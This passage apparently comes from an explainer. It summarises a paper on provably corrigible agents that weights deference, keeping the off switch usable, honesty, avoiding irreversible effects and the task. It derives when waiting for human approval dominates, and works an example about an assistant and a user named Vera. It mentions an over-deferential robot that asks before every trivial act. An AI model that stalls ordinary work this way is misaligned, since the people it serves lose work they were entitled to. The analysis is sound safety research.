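*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* handles the two separately. The agent has five utility functions, which reward it for deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, in that order of priority. It adds them up with weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$, chosen so that the task can never outweigh deference. If task payoffs lie between −$B$ and $B$, one condition is

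$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5.$$

Waiting for approval scores +1 for deference and acting without it scores −1, so waiting gains $2\alpha_1$ over acting. The condition makes this more than the agent could gain from lying, irreversible effects and the task combined. So in the one-round game, the best policy is always to wait for the human, even if the agent is certain what she wants or knows that she often makes mistakes.

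This gives the agent a lasting reason to defer, but it also brings back the problem of the household robot that asks before it touches a cushion. Deference also doesn't guarantee a good result. The paper proves that an agent can be corrigible by its definition and still do harm on average, or be beneficial without being corrigible. It also proves a net benefit over many rounds for an agent that has learned its utilities imperfectly, but only if the lowest expected task payoff in any safe round is at least $B$, the upper limit on all payoffs. Almost no realistic case meets this condition.

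The one-round guarantee of net benefit is more useful. It assumes that being switched off does no harm on average and that the human always presses the switch when she should expect the action to be worse than shutdown. Vera doesn't meet the second condition, because she approves messages unread between meetings. The assistant would ask her about the lease every time, but if B is true she would still lose 8 on average.
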